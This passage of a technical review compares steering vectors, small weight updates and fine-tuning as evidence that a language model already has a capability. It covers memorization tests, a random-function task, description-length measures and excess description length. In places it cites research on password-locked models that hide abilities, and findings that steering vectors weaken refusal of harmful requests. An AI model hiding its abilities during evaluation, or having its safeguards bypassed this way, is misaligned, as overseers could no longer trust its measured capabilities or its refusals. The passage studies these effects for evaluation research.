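The other remedy is to require the right token to lead by a clear margin. With a large enough margin, Llama reproduced every text exactly, but the average length fell to 700 tokens, or 843 when the search was restricted to a smaller space. The original figure of 1,568 is therefore about twice what the model can reliably write from one vector. The test still gives a false positive, since 700 tokens of a new story are far more than the model knew.

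Tarasov and colleagues also measured how many training steps each added token required. The number of steps correlated with how improbable the token was under the frozen model (0.59 in Llama 3.1 8B). Predictable tokens needed almost no steps, and most of the training went into tokens the model would not have predicted. Very little of the model is needed to decode the trained vector. After they cut Llama 3.1 8B down to its first layer and repaired it with a short fine-tune, they still got 97 tokens out of one vector.

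### Would a stricter coherence condition help?

The definition requires coherent text, and a memorized story meets that requirement. A list of random words would fail, but only because the list itself makes no sense.

A stricter condition would require the steered model to keep its other abilities, and Tarasov and colleagues' vectors would fail it. They trained a vector to reproduce the opening of each question in two multiple-choice tests, then put it in front of the unchanged question. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, and from 63.5% to 43.3% on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. Guessing would give 25%. On MMLU, where the model had to write its answer, it scored close to zero because it gave no answers the grader could read. A random vector in the same position did little harm, so the damage came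 from what training had put into the vector.

The damage and the reproduction both depend on the early layers. When Tarasov and colleagues stopped other tokens from reading the vector in the first several layers, HellaSwag accuracy returned to normal and the model could no longer reproduce the text. Doing the same in the late layers, where other tokens attend to the vector most, had little effect on either.

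Adding this condition to the definition would exclude these vectors, but it would also exclude many that bring out real traits, since Bas and Novak found that steering often makes answers less coherent and relevant. Whether a vector meets the condition also depends on the objective used to train it. Wollschläger and colleagues trained refusal directions with a penalty for changing harmless answers, and a similar penalty might reduce the harm from a vector that carries new content. Nobody has shown that a vector can both reproduce a whole text exactly and leave the model able to use that text, which Tarasov and colleagues regard as an open problem. For images, though, vectors can add new content while the model continues to generate images normally.

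### People who don't exist

Meral and colleagues, whose fixed vectors recovered most of the gains from reinforcement learning in image generators, ran a control with six fictional people. One image model drew a portrait of each person from a written description, and another redrew that person in nine more scenes. The researchers fine-tuned a third model, FLUX.1-dev, on the ten images of each person, using a LoRA and the standard DreamBooth method. They then fitted fixed vectors to make the original FLUX.1-dev match the fine-tuned version's predictions.

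They measured success with a face-recognition model, which scored how closely the faces in new images resembled those in the training images. On 25 new prompts, the vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the LoRA's improvement, depending on the person. An evaluator who counted recovering more than two thirds of the improvement as elicitation would conclude that the original model already had latent knowledge of all six people.

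The model could already draw faces, and a new person is a new combination of familiar features. Some of the gain may therefore come from general features, such as age or hair, that a detailed prompt could also have produced. In the examples Meral and colleagues show, the vectors produce faces that have the person's overall look but are recognizably someone else. A similarity score can apparently rise a long way before the face is recognizable as the same person.

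A LoRA with the same number of parameters as the vectors recovered 81–91%, which was 8 to 14 percentage points better than the vectors for each of the six people. But in the image models, a same-size LoRA had shown no detectable advantage after reinforcement learning. Comparing the vectors with a LoRA therefore separates the two cases better than the vectors' score does.

The share of the improvement that the vectors recover doesn't by itself distinguish training on specific subjects from reinforcement learning. For four publicly available DreamBooth subjects, including a cat toy, the vectors recovered 73–95% of the improvement, which overlaps with the 90–96% they recovered after reinforcement learning. Meral and colleagues note that the original model may already have partly known these subjects. The vectors again lost details, such as the toy's painted face, that the LoRA of the same size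 kept more often.

This control has two weaknesses. The fictional-people test differs from the reinforcement-learning cases in both content and training method, so the LoRA's advantage might come from supervised training rather than from new content. Supervised training on something the model already knew would help separate these two explanations. The intervention also uses 152 vectors, totaling 466,944 numbers, so it can hold much more new content than the single vector in the definition.

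### A function drawn at random

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested a single vector on a skill that no model could have learned in pretraining. They created a small neural network with random weights, which turns four whole numbers between −50 and 50 into four others. The language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had to predict the outputs from the inputs. Before training, only 3 of its 3,000 answers even had the right format.

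They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always giving the average output, and negative for anything worse. The best linear formula, which multiplies each input by a constant and adds up the results, scored 0.27. A "teacher" model fine-tuned on 50,000 examples scored 0.92.

The researchers then used subliminal learning, the process by which models have acquired a preference for cats from number sequences, to train a "student" model to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. The teacher wrote word lists and answers to general instructions, and the researchers removed digits and any words connected with the task. The student scored 0.38 on the task without having seen an example of it.

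For comparison, Dubiński and colleagues trained one steering vector directly on 48,000 solved examples and added it to the last token of the prompt at layer 14. The steered model scored 0.39 on new whole-number inputs, matching the student. They then tested it on inputs halfway between whole numbers and on the original whole numbers written as English words.

| Inputs | Steering vector | Student | Teacher | Linear formula |
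|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, as in training | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| Halfway between whole numbers | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Whole numbers written as words | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.27 |

The result on whole numbers is a modest false positive on held-out inputs. The definition's held-out clause doesn't prevent it, because the new inputs came from the same range as the training inputs. The vector has 2,048 numbers, while the random network has only 420. Since a linear formula needs only 20 numbers to score 0.27, the vector may contain a rough approximation of the function that works only for inputs in the form used in training.

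Prompting gives the right result here, unlike in the earlier random-digit test. With 128 solved examples in the prompt, the model's average error was 5.59, slightly worse than the 5.46 from always giving the average output. The steering vector's error was 3.54.

The comparison isn't quite fair to either the vector or the student. Only the vector had solved examples to learn from, but the student's LoRA had far more parameters and changed the attention weights throughout the model. The student's advantage on unfamiliar inputs might come from the LoRA's size, from its acting at many layers or from its effect depending on the input. Training a LoRA of 2,048 parameters on the same examples would help separate these explanations.

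The vector test also used only one of three random networks, the one where the student did best, so its result may not be typical. On the other two, the students scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the linear formula.

### Letter counting

Dubiński and colleagues repeated the comparison on counting how often a letter occurs in a list of 11 to 13 words, a skill the model already had in a weak form. The untrained model was right 27.3% of the time. The best steering vector raised this to 48.8%, while students trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions reached 44.1% or 59.8%, depending on which weights the LoRA could change. The vector's figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose its settings using the same examples they scored it on.

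All the training examples had correct answers between 0 and 10. On lists where the answer was between 11 and 15, the model with the vector got nothing right and the better student got 11.1%. The vector may have learned which answers are common instead of how to count more carefully. The untrained model often undercounts, so a push towards larger numbers could improve its score without improving its counting.

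But the original model was right only 0.1% of the time on these longer counts, so a vector that merely brought out what the model could already do might have failed too. The result is good evidence that the vector didn't teach a general method of counting, but weak evidence about where its improvement on smaller counts came from.

### New links between familiar things

A vector can also add a rule that connects things the model already knows. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, one vector made Qwen3.5 9B answer in French when a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. They had the steered model write 4.5 million number sequences and trained a student model on them. The student answered in French on 8.5% of prompts with female names and on none of the others. The student had no other source for the rule, so the rule must have come from the vector.

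Wang and colleagues' vector for a meaningless codename is similar. Gemma already knew the mathematical function, but nothing in pretraining could have connected it with that codename. Specifying either rule takes very little information, perhaps a few dozen bits, because the model already has the parts. It is more accurate to say that the parts were latent and that training the vector connected them, although the rules themselves count as latent by the steering definition.

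All of these false positives come from trained vectors. Extracted directions may be less likely to carry new content, since nobody optimizes them to produce it. Bas and Novak's extracted vectors for public figures did much worse than prompting, even though the model had learned the facts. If averaging activations transfers so little about Marie Curie, it may transfer even less about someone the model never learned about. This is a guess, because none of these experiments tested extracted directions on content the model lacked.

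### Separating teaching from elicitation

Testing a vector far from its training inputs is more informative than testing it on ordinary held-out inputs, where success is not enough to show that a behavior was latent. A vector that selects a method the model already has should work wherever the model could use that method before, while a vector that holds an approximation fitted to examples should fail away from them. Sinii and colleagues' vectors, trained on grade-school problems, worked almost as well on competition problems as vectors trained for those. The random-function vector failed when the inputs moved by half a unit.

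Most skills weaken on unfamiliar inputs, so an experimenter needs a baseline for the decline. On inputs halfway between whole numbers, the teacher and the student each kept about 76% of their R², while the vector kept 28%. The unfamiliar inputs should also be ones the original model can handle another way, such as with a suitable prompt. Otherwise, as with the longer letter counts, failure is expected whether or not the vector taught the model anything.

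Another test is to compare the steering vector with a LoRA of the same size, whose shift can vary with the input. If the frozen model already does the input-dependent computation, the LoRA should gain little from varying its shift. A large gain means that one constant shift isn't enough for the task, but it doesn't prove the content is new, because an ability already in the model may also require different shifts for different tokens. The comparison doesn't work for a memorized story, since there is only one target and nothing for the LoRA to adapt to. In that case it is better to compare the vector's information gain with the number of bits the model needs to specify the text without the vector.

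Experimenters could also measure the search's false-positive rate by running it on similar tasks with invented content. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability, and the search succeeds 95% of the time when it does. If the search also succeeds on 70% of the invented tasks, a success raises the probability only to 58%. If it succeeds on 5% of them, a success raises the probability to 95%.

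## What steering and fine-tuning cost in the same units

If eliciting an ability takes less than teaching it, the cost of producing a behavior is evidence about whether the model already had it. Many papers describe a steering vector or a fine-tune as small or cheap, but they may mean any of five costs:

- the examples the experimenter needs, such as prompts, demonstrations or graded problems
- the numbers someone must store to apply the change again
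- the bits in the shortest message that would let someone with the same model recreate the change
- the compute spent on finding it
- the damage it does to the model's other abilities

These amounts can differ widely for the same change. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) improved a model's score on mathematics problems by training only 13 numbers. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) trained a LoRA with 2.2 million numbers on three-digit addition. The table compares both with three steering experiments.

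| Change | Examples | Numbers stored | How the experimenters found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction in Llama 3 8B (Arditi and colleagues) | 320 instructions | 4,096 | running the model |
| Vector for one concept in Gemma 2 9B (Bao and colleagues) | 72 demonstrations | 3,584 and a strength | gradient descent |
| A vector at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B (Sinii and colleagues) | thousands of problems | 131,072 | reinforcement learning |
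| 13-number update to Qwen2.5 7B (Morris and colleagues) | 7,500 problems | 13 | reinforcement learning |
| LoRA for addition in Qwen2.5 0.5B (Tan, Du and Feng) | 2,000 problems | 2.2 million | supervised or reinforcement learning |

### Compute

Training a vector saves less compute than its size suggests. A model with 8 billion weights needs about two arithmetic operations per weight to process a token, or 16 billion. Full fine-tuning takes about 48 billion per token, because it also calculates how the error depends on each activation and each weight. Training only a vector or a small LoRA can skip nearly all the calculations for the weights, which leaves about 32 billion. The remaining error calculations run backward from the output and can stop at the vector, so training a vector halfway up the model takes about 24 billion. Training a vector of 4,096 numbers therefore takes half to two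 thirds as much compute per token as training all 8 billion weights.

Extracting a direction takes much less computation than finding the 13-number update because extraction needs no training, although the direction contains far more numbers. Running the model on 256 prompts of 100 tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations. Morris and colleagues sampled four solutions to each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, for a total of 90,000. If each solution had 300 tokens, writing them and training on them would take an 8-billion-parameter model about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 3,000 times as many. They also tried seven learning rates.

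Choosing the layer and token adds to the compute needed for extraction. For a model with 32 layers, Arditi and colleagues might test 160 candidate directions on 64 instructions each, which takes over 10,000 further runs.

Because there are so few numbers to set, they can be found without gradient descent. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) uses Bayesian optimization, which chooses the next values to try based on the scores of earlier attempts.

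Even reinforcement learning can be cheap. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites a project called Tina that used LoRA to substantially improve the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about $9.

### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the third cost, the length of the shortest description, for a whole task. A task T has a set of inputs, a probability for each input and a rule for scoring answers. If θ stands for a model's weights, the cost of reaching score δ with that model is

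C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }

where P is a program and its length is in bits. The same definition without access to the model gives C(T_δ). The information the model contains about the task is the difference:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

Experimenters can only find upper bounds on these lengths. A program that reaches the score proves that the shortest such program is no longer than it is. Proving that no shorter program exists would require ruling out every shorter one, including those still running, and no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish. A high figure is therefore less informative than a low one, because there may be a shorter program that nobody has found. The difference I is even harder to estimate, because estimating C(T_δ) would require finding the shortest program that solves the task without any pretrained model.

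Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the length of a Python script, including any compressed data or weights it contains. They don't count the model, the standard software libraries, or the effort of finding the program, so a prompt that took a year to discover adds the same length as an equally long one that someone wrote at the first attempt.

They tested three base models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, OLMo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of a small photograph, raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs barely improved on that. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised OLMo3-7B's BLEU score from 22.63 to 34.43.

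Most of OLMo3-32B's improvement took a few thousand bits, but the last six points took over 200 times as many. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore set no single cutoff for what counts as a small number of bits.

The best kind of program also changes with length. The shortest programs were mostly prompts, medium-length ones fine-tuned the model on a few examples, and the longest contained LoRA weights. The comparison did not include steering vectors, so their place on the curve is unknown.

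Post-training greatly shortened the program OLMo3-7B needed for GSM8K. The base version needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score. In the post-trained version, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits had little effect. Vergara-Browne and colleagues regard this reduction in length as what it means for post-training to bring knowledge to the surface.

But the reduction doesn't show that post-training only elicited the skill, because teaching a skill also puts information into the weights that a short program can then use. Some teaching is likely, since the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge. The program length needed in the base model is better evidence of what pretraining provided, although the measured length is only an upper bound.

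That upper bound can be very loose. For the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 base model, performance on GSM8K leveled off only at 5 × 10¹⁰ bits. This is about the size of the whole model at 16 bits per weight, so the program presumably stored every fine-tuned weight. A much shorter program may achieve the same result.

### A vector and a fine-tune in bits

The table compares the sizes of several changes to a model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries in its residual stream, such as Llama 3.1 8B, if each number takes 16 bits.

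| Change | Numbers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 13-number update | 13 | 208 |
| One vector at one layer | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| One vector at every layer | 131,072 | 2.1 million |
| Rank-1 LoRA on every weight matrix | about 3 million | about 48 million |
| Full fine-tuning | 8 billion | 128 billion |

By this count, one steering vector is 315 times as large as the 13-number update and 15 times as large as the program that brought OLMo3-32B to 72.2%. However, a vector can usually be described more briefly than by listing its entries.

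Rounding is one way to store a steering vector in fewer bits. Keeping only the sign of each entry takes 4,096 bits, plus a few for the vector's magnitude. If the entries are roughly normally distributed, the rounded vector still has a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original.

An extracted direction can have a much shorter description, because someone with the model can recompute it from the prompts. Turner and colleagues' vector from "Love" and "Hate" can be specified by the two words, a layer and a strength. If each word is one token from a vocabulary of 128,256, the words take 34 bits. Choosing one of 32 layers takes 5 bits and one of 256 strengths takes 8, for a total of 47. The instructions for computing the vector add to this, but they are the same for every pair of words.

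Larger sets of prompts save fewer bits. At 15 tokens per prompt and 5 bits per token, 256 prompts take about 19,000 bits, still less than a third of what the full vector takes. A few prompts can sometimes replace hundreds, as Le and colleagues found with models that hide an ability. If a second model wrote the prompts, as with persona vectors, the description can shrink to a trait's name and definition, but only for someone who also has that second model.

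The only such recipe for a trained vector is its training data and random seed. A fine-tune can also be sent this way. Vergara-Browne and colleagues discuss a method that compresses a fine-tune to about 1 bit per weight, which would be 3 billion bits for SmolLM3. Their largest training set takes only 30 million bits, so sending the data and letting the recipient repeat the training would take 100 times fewer bits. The raw sizes of a vector and a LoRA therefore give little indication of which change contains more information.

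Tan, Du and Feng measured how much larger a fine-tune can be than the information it contains. They trained adapters to memorize random tokens, which can't be compressed, and found that LoRA could store 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained number. Trained input vectors stored only 0.19 bits per number, although Kuratov and colleagues got about 1.2 from one vector in a much larger model.

They then trained the 2.2-million-parameter LoRA on addition, which raised accuracy from 77% to about 94%. To measure how much it had stored about its 2,000 training examples, they compared how well it predicted those answers and the answers to new problems, then subtracted the same difference for adapters trained on other addition problems. Supervised training had stored about 193 bits and reinforcement learning about 57, although the adapter could hold millions. These figures exclude what the adapter learned about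 addition in general, which helps equally with training problems and new ones.

### Thirteen parameters

A rank-1 LoRA on every matrix of Llama 3 8B has at least 3 million numbers. To go lower, Morris and colleagues take apart each frozen weight matrix W by singular value decomposition, which writes it as a sum of simple parts in order of size. They keep the two largest parts, described by the matrices U, Σ and V, and train only how to recombine them:

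W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

Each P is a small, fixed matrix of random numbers. The only trained values are v₁ to v_u, and every matrix in the model can share them. Anyone with the model can recompute U, Σ and V, and can regenerate the P matrices from a random seed. Besides the model and the seed, only the trained values are needed. With u = 13 and 16 bits per value, they take up 26 bytes.

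They trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct in this way on GSM8K, using either reinforcement learning or supervised training on solutions.

| Numbers trained | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because the model has to fit every detail of a demonstration, including many that don't matter, such as its exact wording. A reward indicates only whether an answer was right, which is at most 1 bit of information per sampled solution.

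An update this small can't contain the answers to thousands of training problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same method of training to obtain guarantees of this kind. By a standard bound, if *b* bits describe an update and *n* independent problems were used to train it, then with 95% probability its accuracy on new problems is lower than on the training problems by at most

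√((b·ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n)

The bound is about 10 percentage points for 208 bits and 7,500 problems. It rises to 174 points for a vector of 65,536 bits, so it guarantees nothing. Describing the same vector in 47 bits would lower the bound to about 5 points, provided that the experimenter fixed the description method in advance.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed only its style, perhaps by making its answers longer. The small size of the update supports this, but the size of the improvement is less certain. In a second set of experiments, they report that the model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training, rather than the 76% in the first experiment, and 91.8% after training 13 numbers on harder problems. If the higher baseline is right, training 13 numbers added less than 4 points, and much of the 15-point gain in the first experiment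 may be due to the prompts or the method used to extract answers.

Morris and colleagues took the higher baseline and the scores for full fine-tuning from another paper. According to its title, that paper is about base models, but Morris and colleagues report training instruction-tuned ones. The starting score may therefore belong to a different model, which also casts doubt on their finding that 196 numbers recovered 87% of the gain from full fine-tuning on six mathematics tests.

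The result also doesn't show how many parameters a base model would need. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) notes that the 13-parameter result comes from instruction-tuned models, in which post-training may already have made most of the necessary changes. Llama 3 needed about 500 parameters to reach 85%, and training fewer than five hardly helped. Morris and colleagues mention evidence that Qwen saw similar problems in pretraining, which may explain part of the difference between the two models. They tested only mathematics.

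The update has fewer numbers than a steering vector, but it changes weight matrices throughout the model, so the shift it produces depends on the input.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a similar pattern without the special construction. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the gap between the pretrained and fully fine-tuned models, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Choosing the weights at random keeps the description short because a seed is enough to reproduce the selection. Naming one particular weight out of 8 billion takes 33 bits, twice as many as storing its new value.

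Other papers call much larger changes tiny. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) used a LoRA with 0.27–0.49% as many parameters as the base model to match models trained by reinforcement learning. For an 8-billion-parameter model, that would be 22 to 39 million parameters.

### What reinforcement learning can't install

When reinforcement learning succeeds with small updates, that is partly evidence about the model, because reinforcement learning can reward only what the model already writes. Tan, Du and Feng tested this by hiding secrets in the training data, such as a two-digit code for a certain user. Supervised training stored 92% of the bits in two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones, while reinforcement learning stored none.

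The model never guessed an eight-digit secret, so it never received a reward for one. Even for the two-digit codes that appeared most often, it guessed right at most 10 times in 1,536 attempts. It did store information about the additions, which it usually got right from the start.

This makes success with reinforcement learning better evidence of a latent ability than success with supervised training on the same number of parameters. It isn't conclusive, because rewards for partial success can gradually build a skill that the model would almost never have shown before training. A secret code can't be learned gradually in this way if only the complete answer earns a reward.

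### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much useful information a model gains from training. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, with identical copies of a model. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends them one at a time, in a code based on the model's predictions. An answer the model gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so likelier answers take fewer bits. After each answer, both train their copies on it in exactly the same way.

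By the end, Bob has the same fine-tuned model as Alice. Part of what she sent has made the model better at predicting new answers, and the rest was detail that the trained model still couldn't have predicted. Excess description length, or EDL, is the first part:

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

The sum is the total number of bits Alice sent, where ℓ is the number of bits needed to encode answer yᵢ to question xᵢ before the model trains on that example. *L_test* is the average number of bits needed to encode a new answer under the final model θ*, and *n* is the number of examples.

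Suppose two models start by guessing on four-choice questions, which takes 2 bits per answer, and both end at 0.2 bits per answer after 1,000 examples. The first already has the skill and needs only five examples to recognize the task, so Alice sends 5 × 2 + 995 × 0.2 = 209 bits. Encoding 1,000 new answers with the final model would take 200 bits, so the EDL is 9 bits. The second model learns steadily and averages 1.1 bits per answer, so Alice sends 1,100 bits and the EDL is 900 bits.

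The two have the same score before and after training, but their EDLs differ by a factor of 100. Stopping training earlier gives the following values.

| Examples | Elicitation: EDL | EDL per example | Teaching: EDL | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 bits | 0.9 | 0.09 bits | 0.009 |
| 100 | 9 bits | 0.09 | 9 bits | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 9 bits | 0.009 | 900 bits | 0.9 |

At 100 examples, the EDL is the same for elicitation and teaching, so telling them apart requires measuring how EDL per example changes as examples are added. In elicitation, it falls from the start because later examples add nothing. In teaching, it can rise for a while as the model combines what it has learned. If the answers were random, the EDL would be zero however much the model memorized, because it would never improve on new examples.

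Donoway and colleagues report that experiments on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and a model trained on simple stories follow this pattern. In one test of cause and effect, they first taught a model multiplication in a different notation. Training on the target task then behaved like elicitation and needed 10 to 100 times less information. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, finds that a few bits from a single example can sometimes unlock a large part of a model's best performance, while teaching a model to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more bits.

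A yes-or-no label conveys at most 1 bit on average about which rule applies, because the mutual information between two things never exceeds the entropy of either one. To explain the power of single examples, Donoway and colleagues write that a label with little entropy can carry much more information than that about the rule. This can be true of a rare answer, but not on average. If only one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts "yes", seeing "yes" gives 10 bits, but this happens once in 1,024 cases. A long demonstration can convey many bits because it has many tokens.

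Answer format complicates the measurement, as it did in Sinii and colleagues' experiments. A model that has to learn to put its answers in a box learns this quickly, which can make EDL per example fall early even when the skill itself is new. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer. EDL also depends on the training method, so a badly chosen learning rate can make an ability the model already has seem to need many examples to teach. The theory so far covers only supervised training, so it can't be applied directly to the 13-parameter result.

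### Damage to other abilities

Bao and colleagues measured how steering towards a concept affects unrelated work. The model had to include the concept in its answers while solving grade-school mathematics problems. They compared prompting, adding a vector to only four prompt tokens, and adding a vector to every token. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | No steering | Prompt | Vector on four tokens | Vector on every token |
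|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 79.0 | 61.0 | 50.5 | 10.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93.0 | 88.6 | 68.4 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 97.0 | 93.4 | 78.2 | 6.6 |

Some of the loss comes from the task, since mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in a calculation is distracting however the experimenter brings it about. The loss from prompting is a rough estimate of this part. Most of the loss with the vector on every token must come from the steering itself. On MMLU, the test of general knowledge, both kinds of vector lowered Gemma 2 9B's score from 74.0% to about 55%, while the prompt lowered it to 62.1%.

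The damage from steering depends on what the vector is for and how strongly the experimenter applies it. For example, the vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained on mathematics problems made the model better at mathematics.

Steering can also weaken a model's safeguards. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) found that vectors for unrelated traits made models comply with harmful requests more often, and that removing one learned direction from each vector largely prevented this.

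Fine-tuning has similar side effects. Cao and colleagues, for example, made a model somewhat harmful by training it on secure code, and Ostermann and colleagues list losing earlier abilities as a known risk of full fine-tuning. Ostermann and colleagues rate steering as more specific and easier to undo, but they describe their ratings as indicative and note that few studies compare the two methods directly. Bao and colleagues didn't include a fine-tuned model in their test of mathematics and general knowledge, so their results can't show whether fine-tuning would have done less damage for the same effect.

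### Does cheap steering predict cheap fine-tuning?

Anyone who has a steering vector can build it into the model permanently as a bias, so the shortest description of a weight change that produces the behavior is at most a few bits longer than the shortest description of the vector. This holds only if the vector's side effects are acceptable, because the resulting model has them too.

Fine-tuning may need only a small change to produce a behavior even when steering needs a large one or fails. Hofstätter and colleagues found hidden abilities that fine-tuning recovered but steering did not, and the 13-number update shows that a very small weight change need not be a constant shift.

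Even when a small weight change exists, training may not find it from a few examples. Some evidence suggests that it often does, though. For example, Blank and colleagues found that steering predicted which animals a model would learn to prefer. When a prompt gets a model to show the behavior, its answers can be used both to extract a direction and as demonstrations for fine-tuning, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to be the obstacle. But the two methods can need different numbers of examples. In password-locked models, a direction from a handful of multiple-choice questions could be enough, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred demonstrations to fine-tune theirs on that kind of question.

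No study has measured what steering and fine-tuning each require for a wide range of behaviors in the same model. Excess description length would be a suitable measure because it also applies when only a vector is trained. An experimenter could train a vector, a LoRA of the same size and the full model on the same examples, and record the bits, examples and compute each needs to reach the same score with the same damage. The behaviors should include some the model is known to have and some it is known to lack. Without such data, a steering vector that takes few bits puts an upper limit on the bits needed to change the weights, but it gives no reliable estimate of the examples or compute that fine-tuning would take.
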